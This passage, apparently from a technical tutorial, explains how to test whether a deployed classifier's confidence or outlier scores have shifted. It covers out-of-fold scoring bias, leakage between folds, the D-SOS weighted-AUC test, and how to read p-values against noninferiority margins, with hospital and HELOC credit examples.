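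The benefit of using every case depends on how many there are. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) compares these methods for flagging single outliers, using *conformal* p-values, which rank a new case's score among the scores of ordinary cases. On a dataset of 223 cases, an isolation forest found 2.7% of the outliers with a held-out set and 34.5% with out-of-bag scoring. On a dataset of 6,435 cases, the figures were 39.4% and 40.0%.

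Part of the gain on small datasets applies only to judging single cases. With m reference cases, a single new case can't get a p-value below 1/(m + 1), however strange it is. A test on a whole population combines many deployment scores, so a small reference set limits it less.

### What remains unequal

Only the held-out set gives exactly exchangeable scores. The other methods remove most of the in-sample bias but still score the two populations a little differently.

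A fold model learns from fewer cases than the deployed model, which usually makes the training cases look slightly more like outliers than they should. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest neighbour. With K folds, a training case has only (K − 1)/K as many possible neighbours as a deployment case, so its nearest one tends to be further away. If the data are evenly spread and nothing has changed, the AUC is (K − 1)/(2K − 1) instead of 0.5, which is 0.444 for five folds and 0.474 for ten. A one-sided test will then miss some real shifts.

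We can avoid this by scoring both populations with the same models. For each of the K folds, the fold model scores its left-out training cases and all the deployment cases, and we compute the AUC. We then average the K AUCs. This is a population version of CV+ or, with one case per fold, the jackknife+. The disadvantage is that the deployment scores come from the fold models, not from the model the user wants to monitor.

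Hennhöfer and Preisach found that matching the models that score training and new points sometimes matters a lot. They aimed for at most 10% of flagged cases to be false alarms. On the Musk dataset, which has 166 features, 18.9% of one detector's flagged cases were false alarms when out-of-bag training scores were compared with new scores from a model fitted to all the data. Matching the models reduced this to 7.6%. But the 18.9% result was the only clear violation of the 10% limit across three detectors and eight datasets, so an unmatched comparison is often good enough.

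In a forest of 500 trees, each training case is scored only by the 184 or so trees that did not see it, while each deployment case is scored by all 500. An average over fewer trees varies more. Confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so when p is near 0.5, extra variation in either direction raises mean confidence. For a patient on whom the trees are evenly split, mean confidence is about 0.529 with 184 trees and 0.518 with 500.

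Training cases look more certain when they are scored by fewer trees than deployment cases, which can contribute to a false alarm. This mostly affects cases with vote shares near 0.5. If the trees were evenly split on a tenth of each population and clearly more certain about the rest, the AUC would be only about 0.5015. *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation* (2019) notes that out-of-bag errors resemble test errors from a random fraction of the trees. This suggests that an easy fix is to score each deployment case with a random 184 trees as well.

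**A tilt towards the wrong class.** Leaving out an ill patient makes the remaining training data slightly healthier, and leaving out a well patient does the reverse. With N cases and mean label μ, leaving out case j changes the mean to

μ₋ⱼ = (μN − yⱼ)/(N − 1)

Predictions that lean towards the average therefore lean away from the left-out label. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) tested logistic regression on random data, where its AUC for predicting labels should have been 0.5 but averaged 0.23 with leave-one-out. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier were much less affected, at 0.48 each.

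An extreme example shows how leaving out each training case can distort a comparison of confidence. Suppose a model ignores its inputs and always outputs the share of ill patients in its training data, which contains 50 ill and 50 well patients. Its confidence, meaning the probability it gives the likelier outcome, is 0.5 for every deployment case. Leaving out an ill patient changes the output to 49/99, and leaving out a well one changes it to 50/99, so confidence is about 0.505 for every training case. The AUC is 1 even though the difference is tiny, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

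With 25 ill patients and 75 well ones, the AUC is 0.25 instead, and the same flaw would hide a real shift. Models that actually use their inputs give more varied predictions, so the problem is usually much smaller for them.

Out-of-bag scores have a similar bias, because trees trained without a given ill patient tend to have fewer ill patients in their samples. Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest’s out-of-bag error*, simulated data with balanced classes and inputs unrelated to the label. With 20 cases and 1,000 input variables, the out-of-bag error was 10 to 30 percentage points too high. With 1,000 cases and 10 variables, there was no visible bias. Ten-fold cross-validation had the same problem. If most of a forest's predictions are right, this bias lowers confidence on the training cases and could hide a drop in confidence in deployment.

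*Stratification* largely fixes this by keeping the class proportions the same in every fold or every tree's sample. For the model that ignores its inputs, stratified folds with exactly matching proportions return the AUC to 0.5. For leave-one-out, Austin and colleagues propose also removing a random case of the opposite class each time. This makes the left-out cases comparable with each other, but not necessarily with cases scored by the full model. If 25 of 100 patients are ill, each reduced training set has 24 ill patients out of 98, so the model that ignores its inputs would have a confidence of 0.755 on training cases and 0.750 on deployment cases.

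The training scores are not independent, because each training case helps fit the models that score cases in other folds, and all the cases in a fold share a model. If one fold's model tends to give unusually high or low scores, all the scores in that fold shift together. A permutation test treats the scores as exchangeable, so its p-values are only approximate. Hennhöfer and Preisach say their conformal p-values are also approximate, and they support them with experiments rather than a proof.

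Out-of-bag models have a proven guarantee in a related problem, building prediction intervals for single new cases. Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, proved that an interval built this way and meant to cover the truth 90% of the time covers it at least 80% of the time, for any distribution of the data. In their experiments, the coverage was close to 90%. The proof requires a random number of bootstrap samples, because with a fixed number the method treats the new case slightly differently from the training cases. The result does not imply a similar guarantee for a test comparing two populations.

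### Leakage between folds

Out-of-fold scoring assumes that leaving out a case removes its influence on the model. If the data contain a copy of the case, the model can learn from the copy, and the in-sample bias returns. Suppose 20% of training cases have an exact duplicate in another fold. If the score is the distance to the nearest neighbour, those cases score zero. Even if the other 80% are scored fairly, the AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 when there is no shift, instead of 0.5.

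Several records from one patient cause a similar problem, even if they are not identical. Out-of-bag scoring is especially vulnerable. If a patient has five records, only about 1.8% (e⁻⁴) of the trees trained without one record were also trained without the other four, so nearly all the "out-of-bag" trees for that record have been trained on the same patient.

*Grouped* folds solve this problem by keeping all of a patient's records together. For a forest, this means drawing bootstrap samples of patients instead of records. Copies can be grouped in the same way or deleted. But grouping doesn't make a patient's records independent of each other, so the test should also keep each patient's scores together when it shuffles them. If each of 200 patients has five nearly identical records, the 1,000 scores contain little more information than 200 would, and shuffling them individually makes the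 p-values too small.

Grouping folds by patient assumes that the deployment patients are new. If many of them were also in the training data, the deployed model has an advantage on them that the models scoring the reference cases lack. It would then be best to run the comparison separately for new and returning patients.

Random folds can also leak information across time. A model that scores a patient from March may have been trained on patients treated the same week, with the same equipment and during the same outbreak. In deployment, the model is trained only on past cases. Time-ordered folds reproduce this by fitting a model on January to June and scoring July, then fitting on January to July and scoring August, and so on. The earliest cases get no scores, and the first models are trained on less data.

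Time-ordered folds still don't make cases from different months exchangeable. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) discusses how, in single-case tests, using information about time, place or group can break the exchangeability that standard methods need. Its method needs only a weaker condition, that each ordinary new case can be swapped with a reference case paired with it.

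Tuning causes a subtler leak. If a team tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best out-of-fold results, that setting happens to suit these cases, so their scores are slightly too good. Repeating the whole search inside each fold's training data avoids this but multiplies the computation. A held-out set also works if nobody uses it for tuning, early stopping or choosing the outlier score.

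Preparing the data can also leak labels. Suppose we replace each patient's ward with the share of ill patients on that ward, calculated from all the training data. Each patient's own label then affects the inputs of every model, including those meant to leave the patient out. We should therefore repeat steps like this for each fold, using only the patients who are not held out.

### Checking the procedure on an unchanged population

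It is hard to predict how these small biases will combine, since some cause false alarms and others hide real shifts. But we can measure their combined effect by running the procedure on data where we know that nothing has changed:

1. Take a random slice of the training population, ideally as large as a typical deployment batch, and call it "deployment".
2. Run the whole procedure on the remaining cases, including data preparation, tuning, fitting and scoring.
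3. Test whether the slice scores worse, and record the p-value.
4. Repeat with a few hundred different slices.

If the procedure is sound, the p-values should be roughly uniform, with about 5% below 0.05, half below 0.5, and 5% above 0.95. In 200 runs we would expect about ten p-values below 0.05, and anything from 4 to 16 could easily be chance. That range is only a guide, because the slices overlap and the runs aren't independent.

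Too many small p-values mean that the training points look less outlying than they should, as happens with in-sample scoring. Too many p-values near 1 mean that they look more outlying than they should, as in the nearest-neighbour example with five folds. A user who checks only the false-alarm rate would miss the second problem, because p-values near 1 do not trigger alarms.

A bias that goes unnoticed in a small slice can dominate the result in a large one. An AUC of 0.474 is less than half a standard deviation from 0.5 with 50 cases in each group, but two standard deviations away with 1,000 in each.

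The check can also miss leakage if the data contain duplicates and the slices are drawn at random. A slice will then include copies of cases that stay in the training portion. Both groups benefit from the leak, so the p-values can look fine even though real deployment cases have no such copies. Drawing the slice by patient, with duplicates grouped together, exposes the problem.

Random slices also don't show how much scores ordinarily change over time. To measure that, one can treat each past month as the "deployment" slice and fit only on earlier data. We shouldn't expect uniform p-values, because the population may really have changed from month to month. But if the test raises an alarm for most past months and the model worked well in all of them, the hospital will learn very little from an alarm next month.

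## How is a difference between the two score distributions tested?

Once every case has a fair score, we have one list of scores from training and another from deployment. General two-sample tests check whether their distributions differ, or whether scores in one list tend to be higher. D-SOS tests more specifically for an excess of high outlier scores in deployment.

### General tests and what they detect

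The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test* compares the shares of training and deployment cases that score at or below each possible threshold. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the three-band example, the low band contains 50% of training cases and 20% of deployment cases. The low and middle bands together contain 80% and 50%, so the largest gap is 0.3. With 100 cases in each group, a gap above about 0.19 gives a p-value below 0.05.

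The *Mann–Whitney test* tests the AUC, since its statistic is the AUC multiplied by the number of pairs. It detects a tendency for deployment scores to be higher or lower than training scores, but it can miss other changes. Suppose both sets of scores are normal with the same mean, but the deployment scores are twice as spread out. The AUC is then 0.5, and more data will not help the test detect the change. The KS gap is 0.16, so the KS test will detect it if there are enough cases. samesame's documentation page *Shift testing* recommends a two-sided AUC test for detecting any difference between two groups, but that test would miss this difference in spread.

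A *domain-classifier test* trains a classifier on half the cases from each population and checks whether it can distinguish the remaining cases better than chance. Even with the outlier score as its only input, the classifier can learn that both very high and very low scores tend to come from deployment. In the example with doubled spread, the best possible classifier is right 66% of the time, and 66 correct classifications on 100 held-out cases give a p-value of about 0.001. The drawback is that half the data go to training. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) also uses the classifier's accuracy to measure the size of a shift.

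Rabanser and colleagues compared tests like these in 2018. Their best method ran a KS test on each of a classifier's class probabilities and declared a shift if the smallest p-value was below 0.05 divided by the number of classes. This division, called the *Bonferroni correction*, accounts for running several tests at once. The method's detection rates, given earlier, rose from 19% with 10 deployment cases to 79% with 10,000. At the same sample sizes, the domain-classifier test had rates of 1% and 67%. Using the predicted classes without their probabilities gave 3% and 57%, so the probabilities held much of the useful information.

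Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced detection rates from that study with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points. But when they ran KS tests on 11 columns of a shopping site's data, the tests flagged every batch, including the unshifted ones. Some columns behaved like ID numbers, and their values differed between the reference and new data because of how the samples were drawn. A test on the model's confidence would avoid this problem unless the model used those columns.

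In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) chose ten confidence thresholds and calculated, for each one, a lower bound on the share of unshifted images that should exceed it. Their detector raises an alarm if too few images in a new window exceed the thresholds, and it needs to store only the thresholds and bounds. With a million reference images, it took less than a thousandth of a second per window, compared with 95 seconds for the KS method.

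With windows of 50 images and a standard network, the new detector separated shifted from unshifted windows with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the KS method and 0.74 for a t-test on average entropy. The new detector also used entropy, so its advantage over the t-test must come from how it compares the scores. A t-test compares only averages, so it can miss changes that affect one part of the distribution. However, the new detector's p-values are doubtful because its final step treats ten results from the same image as independent.

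General tests can detect differences that don't matter. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found on four tabular datasets that even detectors based on confidence can respond strongly to shifts that barely lower accuracy. Kamulete designed D-SOS to reduce such false alarms.

### How D-SOS weights the scores

D-SOS starts from the *contamination rate*, the share of a population's cases that score above a given threshold. If 10% of training cases and 25% of deployment cases exceed a threshold, the contamination rates there are 0.10 and 0.25. The ROC curve plots these two rates against each other.

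The AUC treats all parts of the training distribution alike. D-SOS instead gives each threshold the weight

w = (1 − training contamination rate)²

A threshold gets a weight of 0.81 if 10% of training cases exceed it, 0.25 if half do, and 0.01 if 90% do. Differences between the two distributions therefore count most at high outlier scores.

Let u be the share of training cases at or below a threshold, so that w = u², and let C(u) be the share of deployment cases above that threshold. The D-SOS statistic is the *weighted AUC*, or WAUC:

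WAUC = ∫₀¹ u² C(u) du

This integral has a simpler form. Give each deployment case a *training percentile* U, the share of training cases that score below it. If scores are continuous, so that there are no ties, we can find the WAUC in three steps:

1. A deployment case at percentile U is above the threshold for every u less than U, and for no other u.
2. Its contribution to the integral is therefore ∫₀ᵁ u² du = U³/3.
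3. Averaging over the deployment cases gives WAUC = (mean of U³)/3.

So the WAUC is one third of the mean of U³, where U is the percentile of a deployment score among the training scores. Without the weights, the same steps give the mean of U, which is the ordinary AUC.

Suppose four deployment cases have training percentiles of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.512, 0.729 and 1, with a mean of 0.5915, so the WAUC is about 0.197. The case at 1.0 accounts for 42% of the total and the case at 0.5 accounts for 5%.

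If nothing has changed, the percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1. The mean of U³ is then 1/4, and the WAUC is 1/12, or about 0.083. If every deployment case scores above every training case, all the percentiles are 1 and the WAUC reaches its maximum of 1/3.

The table shows how the three statistics respond to different changes. The second, fourth and fifth rows assume normally distributed scores. The last row gives the value each statistic must exceed to be significant at the 5% level with 100 cases from each population. The tests for the AUC and WAUC are one-sided.

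| Change in deployment scores | KS gap | AUC | WAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| All scores rise by 0.3 standard deviations | 0.119 | 0.584 | 0.111 |
| 10% of cases now score above every training case | 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.108 |
| Same mean, twice the spread | 0.161 | 0.500 | 0.115 |
| Same mean, half the spread | 0.161 | 0.500 | 0.058 |
| The lowest-scoring quarter moves up into the next quarter | 0.250 | 0.563 | 0.088 |
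| *Needed for significance* | *0.19* | *0.567* | *0.105* |

The WAUC rises when the spread doubles, because the extra high scores are weighted more heavily than the extra low ones. It falls when the spread halves, so a one-sided test does not detect that change. In the row where the lowest quarter moves up, the KS gap is easily large enough to be significant, but the WAUC hardly moves. Kamulete intended the WAUC to discount this kind of shift, in which very typical cases become only fairly typical.

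The weights make D-SOS good at finding a small group of extreme outliers. A test on the ordinary AUC needs about 2.3 times as many cases as D-SOS to detect such a group equally often. If all the scores rise slightly, as in the second row, D-SOS needs about 16% more cases than the AUC test.

The WAUC is an average, so a drop in some scores can hide a rise in others. Suppose a quarter of deployment cases score above every training case and the rest score below every training case. The mean of U³ is then exactly 1/4, so the WAUC is 1/12, the same as if nothing had changed. This could happen in a milder form at a hospital that gained some very unusual patients and many very ordinary ones. A plot of the two sets of scores would reveal the change.

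### From the WAUC to a p-value

The null hypothesis of D-SOS is that deployment scores are not worse than training scores, so only a high WAUC counts as evidence against it. To calculate a p-value, we need to know how much the WAUC varies by chance.

If U is uniform, the variance of U³ is 1/7 − 1/16 = 9/112. The WAUC divides U³ by 3, so each deployment case contributes a variance of 1/112. The percentiles are also uncertain, because we estimate them from a limited number of training cases. Allowing for both gives the standard deviation

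√[(1/112) · (1 + n_dep/n_train) / n_dep]

where n_dep and n_train are the numbers of deployment and training cases. With 100 of each, the standard deviation is 0.0134. A one-sided 5% test therefore raises an alarm when the WAUC exceeds 1/12 + 1.645 × 0.0134, or about 0.105.

Kamulete gives three ways to obtain the p-value.

**Permutation with refitting** repeatedly shuffles the cases between the two groups, refits the scoring model and recomputes the WAUC. Any leftover difference in how the two groups are scored therefore affects the shuffled results too, which makes the test exact if the cases are exchangeable. However, refitting after every shuffle is slow. It can also be impractical when the score is a classifier's confidence, because the classifier needs labels for the deployment cases shuffled into the training group. Other scoring models, such as isolation forests and domain classifiers,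 can be refitted without those labels.

**Sample splitting** means fitting the scoring model on one part of the data and testing the scores of the rest. It has the same advantages and drawbacks as a held-out reference set.

The fastest option is **out-of-sample scores with the asymptotic null**. It scores the training cases with out-of-bag or cross-validated models, as described in the previous section, and compares the WAUC with a normal distribution that has the standard deviation above. *Asymptotic* means the normal approximation becomes accurate as the samples grow.

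Kamulete recommends a permutation test on the scores instead when samples are small. We can see why from the dsos source code, *R/wauc-statistic.R*. With n training cases and no ties, the average WAUC that the code produces when nothing has changed is

(n + 1)(n + 2) / (12n²)

The average is 0.096 for 20 training cases and 0.086 for 100, compared with 0.083 (1/12) for a very large sample. A test that assumes an average of exactly 1/12 therefore raises too many false alarms. With 100 cases in each group, the false-alarm rate is about 7 or 8% instead of 5%.

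Ties cause a bigger problem because they can inflate the WAUC when there is no shift. In the three-band example, if deployment cases have the same 50/30/20 split as training cases, the code gives a WAUC of 0.181, which is more than seven standard deviations above 1/12 for samples of 100. Something similar could happen with a small decision tree that outputs only a few different probabilities. The code returns 1/12 when every score is the same, but it doesn't correct for partial ties. A permutation test avoids the problem because the shuffled data contain the same ties. The ordinary AUC also avoids it because it averages 0.5 under no shift, whether or not there are ties.

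### How D-SOS performs in simulations

Kamulete simulated training data from two equally large clusters of points, with 4, 8 or 16 features and 400, 800 or 1,600 cases in each population. The clusters are normally distributed and centred at (1, 1, …, 1) and (−1, −1, …, −1), and each feature has a variance of 1. Nine settings have no shift. The others cover five kinds of shift, each at three intensities:

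| Shift | What changes in deployment |
|---|---|
| Label shift | The sizes of the clusters swap, from 49/51, 47/53 or 45/55 |
| Corrupted sample | 1%, 2% or 4% of cases come from a cluster absent in training |
| Mean shift | One cluster's centre moves by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 along one feature |
| Noise shift | The variance of one feature in one cluster rises to 1.1, 1.2 or 1.4 |
| Dependency shift | Two unrelated features in one cluster gain a correlation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 |

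Kamulete repeated the simulations 500 times per setting and counted wins and ties between D-SOS and general tests. One of these, the *energy test*, checks whether cases from different populations are further apart, on average, than cases from the same population. It did better than D-SOS in some settings, but not all.

The design helps to explain why. Under the label shift, the two clusters are equally far from the overall centre, so swapping their sizes doesn't change how far cases are from it. If the outlier score measures that distance, D-SOS has nothing to detect, but the energy test can still respond to there being more cases on one side. Several of the shifts, however, affect only one or two features. As the number of features grows, these shifts become harder for the energy test to detect, because tests based on distances between cases lose power when irrelevant features are added.

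Some of the simulated shifts are also very small. In the mildest corrupted sample, about 4 of 400 deployment cases come from the new cluster. Even if all of them score above every training case, a 5% test on the WAUC detects the shift only about 10% of the time. With 4% corruption and 1,600 cases, it detects the shift about 90% of the time. When a fraction ε of cases become extreme outliers and the rest stay the same, the WAUC is 1/12 + ε/4.

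No model makes predictions in these simulations, so they measure how well the tests detect changes in the data but not whether those changes would lower a model's accuracy.

### Does a large p-value mean that deployment is safe?

The documentation page samesame's *nit* describes D-SOS as a noninferiority test with no pre-specified margin. The term comes from medicine, where researchers run a *noninferiority trial* to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. They first choose a *margin*, the largest loss they will accept. Their null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least that margin, so a small p-value is evidence that any loss is smaller than the margin.

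D-SOS reverses this. Its null hypothesis is that deployment is *not* worse, so a small p-value is evidence of a problem, and a large one means only that the test didn't find a problem. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, make the same point about tests for equal distributions: failing to reject the null may just mean that there were too few data. They distinguish several kinds of test by their null hypotheses. Here is how D-SOS fits in:

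| Test | Null hypothesis | What a small p-value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-sample test | Same distribution | Some difference |
| D-SOS | Deployment is not worse | Deployment is worse, by any amount |
| One-sided test with a tolerance | Worse by no more than the margin | Worse by more than the margin |
| Noninferiority test | Worse by at least the margin | Any loss is smaller than the margin |

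Another page, samesame's *Noninferiority Test (D-SOS)*, applies the test to a trial of two treatments for leg discomfort. Twenty-eight patients took the standard treatment, Armanaleg, and 42 took a new one, Bowl. The D-SOS p-value is 0.12, and according to the page, a large p-value is a sign of noninferiority.

The data support Bowl's noninferiority only if the margin is generous. Average relief was 10.07 points with Armanaleg and 9.40 with Bowl, on a scale where individual scores ranged from 4 to 16. A standard 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from Bowl being 1.75 points worse to 0.42 points better. Bowl passes a 5% noninferiority test if doctors would accept a loss of 2 points, but fails if they would accept only 1. Without a margin, we can't say whether Bowl is noninferior.

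The word "noninferior" overstates what a proper trial shows, because a treatment can pass while being slightly worse. The European drug regulator warns that the term could be misleading if taken literally (EMA, 2005).

The same mistake could be serious in monitoring. If 10% of a hospital's new patients score above every training patient, D-SOS with 100 patients from each population will miss the change about 40% of the time. A hospital that took a large p-value as proof of safety would also have an incentive to test as few patients as possible, since smaller samples produce large p-values more often.

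A reasonable argument for leaving out the margin is that few people have a view on what WAUC would be unacceptable, whereas doctors can say how much loss of pain relief would matter to a patient. With D-SOS, people can look for signs of a harmful shift without choosing that threshold. A significant result is therefore useful as a warning, but a nonsignificant result does not establish noninferiority.

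### Does D-SOS ignore negligible shifts?

The D-SOS p-value depends on whether the WAUC exceeds its no-shift value by more than chance variation, which shrinks as the samples grow. A small shift can therefore be significant in large samples, even though Kamulete's paper presents D-SOS as a test for shifts that are not negligible, with the null hypothesis that the new sample is "not substantively worse". The table shows how the 5% critical value falls as the samples grow, with the same number of cases from each population. The last column gives the share of extreme outliers that would raise the average WAUC to that value.

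| Cases in each population | WAUC needed for an alarm | Equivalent share of extreme outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.105 | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.0855 | 0.88% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0836 | 0.088% |

With a million cases in each population, D-SOS will raise an alarm about half the time when fewer than one case in a thousand has become an extreme outlier. Whether a shift this small is negligible depends on the application, which the test doesn't take into account. The critical value approaches 1/12 only if both samples grow. With only 1,000 reference cases, it stays above 0.088 no matter how many deployment cases there are.

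Liu and Gandy note that an ordinary significance test of whether two distributions are exactly equal will eventually reject that hypothesis as data accumulate, because real distributions are never exactly equal. Unlike these tests, D-SOS will not keep raising alarms if the new cases are clearly more typical than the old ones. But if the deployment cases are even slightly worse by its measure, it will raise an alarm once the sample is large enough.

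D-SOS gives low scores less weight, so it needs more data to detect changes among typical cases, but it can still detect them. When the lowest-scoring quarter of cases moves into the next quarter, as in the earlier table, the WAUC rises only to 0.088. D-SOS will rarely detect this with 100 cases in each group, but with 10,000 it will detect it about 96% of the time, even though the number of high scores hasn't changed.

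A better defence is that users can look at the size of the WAUC as well as the p-value. Under the formula for extreme outliers, a WAUC of 0.090 corresponds to about 2.7% of cases becoming extreme outliers, whatever the sample size. Many milder changes could produce the same WAUC, so the percentage indicates the scale of the shift rather than the actual number of outliers.

One could also require a shift to reach a minimum size before acting on it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which tests companies' pricing algorithms for disparities, includes a rule that a shift must be statistically significant and exceed 10% in relative terms. A rule like this would stop D-SOS from raising alarms about tiny shifts in huge samples. But if the sample is too small, the absence of an alarm still wouldn't show that the shift is small.

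### Adding a margin with the Bayes factor option

The software for D-SOS has an option that can do both. It uses the *Bayesian bootstrap*, which repeatedly gives the cases random weights and recomputes the WAUC, to produce a range of plausible values called a *posterior distribution*. It then computes a *Bayes factor*:

Bayes factor = (share of the posterior above a threshold) / (share at or below it)

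According to samesame's *Bayes factors*, a one-sided p-value of p corresponds to a Bayes factor of (1 − p)/p, so a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to 19. At the dsos package's default threshold of 1/12, the Bayes factor provides almost the same information as the p-value. In the leg discomfort example, converting the Bayes factor to a p-value gives 0.116, compared with 0.122 from the permutation test. Like the p-value, the Bayes factor tends to flag tiny shifts in large samples.

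Raising the threshold lets the test check whether a shift is larger than a tolerable amount. Suppose a hospital decides in advance that it can tolerate a WAUC of up to 0.10, which corresponds to 6.7% of patients becoming extreme outliers. The table shows what the hospital could conclude from an observed WAUC of 0.088 in a small sample and a large one, using a normal approximation to the posterior.

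| Cases in each population | p-value for any worsening | Posterior probability that the WAUC exceeds 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | Less than one in a million |

The large sample shows that the shift is almost certainly within the tolerance, while the small one leaves a 19% chance that it is not. Judging by the p-values alone, the hospital would worry about the large sample and feel reassured by the small one. As *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* explains, when a difference really is tolerable, more data make it easier for a test with a margin to confirm it.

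In samesame's current version, users can set the threshold only if they ask for the posterior, and the threshold doesn't affect the p-value. A high Bayes factor then indicates that the shift exceeds the tolerance, and a very low one, such as 1/19, indicates that it doesn't. A value in between means the hospital needs more data.

A confidence interval can also be used to test for equivalence. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting the interval with the margin, so that readers can see the decision and how much it depends on the margin. To show equivalence at the 5% level in each direction, the 90% interval must lie entirely within the margins. A hospital concerned only about worsening would just need the upper limit to be below 0.10.

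Analysts have to fix the margin before they see the results, since otherwise they could easily choose one that the data will pass. Choosing a good margin is harder, because a limit on the WAUC restricts how unusual or uncertain the cases may become but doesn't restrict how much accuracy may fall.

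## What can a fall or rise in confidence mean?

A test can show that a model's confidence is lower in deployment than in training, but not why. A hospital's patients may have become harder to diagnose, a laboratory may have started reporting results in different units, or the analyst may have scored the training patients in a way that biased the comparison. Each cause calls for a different response, and if patients have become harder to diagnose, the hospital may not need to change the model.

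### Causes of a fall in confidence

| Cause | Why confidence falls | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More borderline cases | More cases lie where the classes overlap | Do their nearest training cases have mixed labels? |
| Changed class mix | A class that the model is less sure about becomes more common | Has the share of each predicted class changed? |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The model has little data on such cases | Are they far from every training case? |
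| Broken input data | Errors make ordinary cases look odd | Does any column have new codes, units or gaps? |
| Unfair scoring | In-sample scores make training cases look too certain | Does the drop also appear on training cases that the model didn't see? |

**Borderline cases** lower confidence even if the model is perfect. In the invented hospital, 10% of patients under 65 are ill and 50% of older patients are. A model that has learned these risks exactly has a confidence of 0.9 for younger patients and 0.5 for older ones. When the hospital goes from 500 younger and 300 older patients to 300 younger and 500 older, mean confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.65, although every predicted risk is still right. Retraining won't help, because age doesn't distinguish the older patients who are ill from those who aren't, but adding a new blood test might.

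Such patients need not look unusual, as Kamulete's *A 10-minute Crash Course* shows with the iris data. A distance score helps distinguish borderline cases, which tend to be close to many training cases, from unfamiliar ones, which are far from all of them.

**Broken input data** can be hard to distinguish from a real change in population. The HELOC dataset, which holds credit records of people seeking a loan secured on their home, uses the codes −9, −8 and −7 for special values such as missing data. According to its notes, OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023) converts these codes to missing values, but the same page counts no missing values in any column. Training on one version and deploying on the other could easily cause a false shift. For example, in the column for months since a customer's last missed payment, a decision tree trained without the codes would treat −9 as lower than any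 real value, so a customer with no information would look like one who had just missed a payment.

This kind of error could also raise confidence, if the model became more confident that these customers would default. Data errors often start abruptly and affect every case from one source, so it helps to plot confidence by day and by source before running more complex analyses.

**Unfair scoring** is the easiest cause to rule out, by running the earlier check on random slices of the training population.

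### When only the class mix changes

Suppose a model's mean confidence is 0.95 on cases from class A and 0.75 on cases from class B. The mix then moves from 80% A and 20% B to 60% A and 40% B:

- Training: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91
- Deployment: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87

Average confidence has fallen by four percentage points, but nothing has changed within either class. The drop is easy to detect. If every case had its class's mean confidence, a one-sided permutation test with 100 cases from each population would give a p-value of about 0.002.

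With labels, we could compare confidence within each true class and see that it hadn't changed. Without them, we can compare it only within each predicted class, where the mix of true classes can differ between training and deployment. Suppose the model correctly classifies 95% of A cases and 75% of B cases. It then predicts B for 19% of training cases and 33% of deployment cases. Among the cases it predicts to be B, the share that really are B rises from 79% to 91%, so confidence within that group may change too.

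A better check is to estimate the new class mix. If π is the share of B cases in deployment, the model predicts B for a share 0.75π + 0.05(1 − π) of them. Setting this equal to 0.33 gives

π = (0.33 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.4

A 60/40 class mix should produce a mean confidence of 0.87. If the observed mean were 0.80, the change in class mix would explain four points of the eleven-point drop from 0.91, and something else would have to explain the other seven. The calculation assumes that the cases within each class haven't changed, so a large unexplained remainder is also a reason to distrust the estimated mix.

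In this example, accuracy also falls from 91% to 87%. But if the model were right 85% of the time in both classes, confidence would fall by the same amount while accuracy stayed at 85%.

The class mix seems to matter a lot. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on up to 15 prediction tasks, including hospital readmission and school exercises, each with a natural shift such as a move to new schools. The size of the accuracy gap correlated with the change in class mix (about 0.7), but had no clear relation to their rough measures of covariate and concept shift. However, they included only tasks where accuracy changed, and for some tasks they picked the split that reduced it most, so the correlation might be weaker among ordinary deployments.

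### A credit model that becomes more confident

The HELOC data also provide an example of rising confidence. In samesame's *How to: Monitor a credit risk model*, a random forest learns to predict which customers will default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. One input is a risk estimate from an outside company, where a higher number means a safer customer. The training population is the 7,683 customers with an estimate above 63, and the deployment population is the 2,188 customers with an estimate of 63 or below.

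A companion guide, samesame's *How to: Monitor model confidence*, uses the same forest and the same split. Together they give three results:

| Score | Direction of change | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier's probability | Higher in deployment | AUC 1.0000 | 0.0002 |
| Predicted default risk | Higher in deployment | WAUC 0.2483 | 0.0001 |
| LogitGap, tested for a fall in confidence | Higher in deployment (more confident) | WAUC 0.0409 | 1.0000 |

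The domain classifier was bound to succeed because one of its inputs is the risk estimate, and a single cut just above 63 on that column separates the groups perfectly. The risk estimate accounts for 64% of the classifier's total feature importance. The next two columns, both about missed payments, account for about 7% and 6%. Refitting the classifier without the risk estimate would show how much the customers differ in other ways.

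The WAUC for predicted risk is far above the 0.083 expected with no shift and not very far from the maximum of 0.333. It would have the same value if every deployment customer had a predicted risk at the 91st percentile of the training customers.

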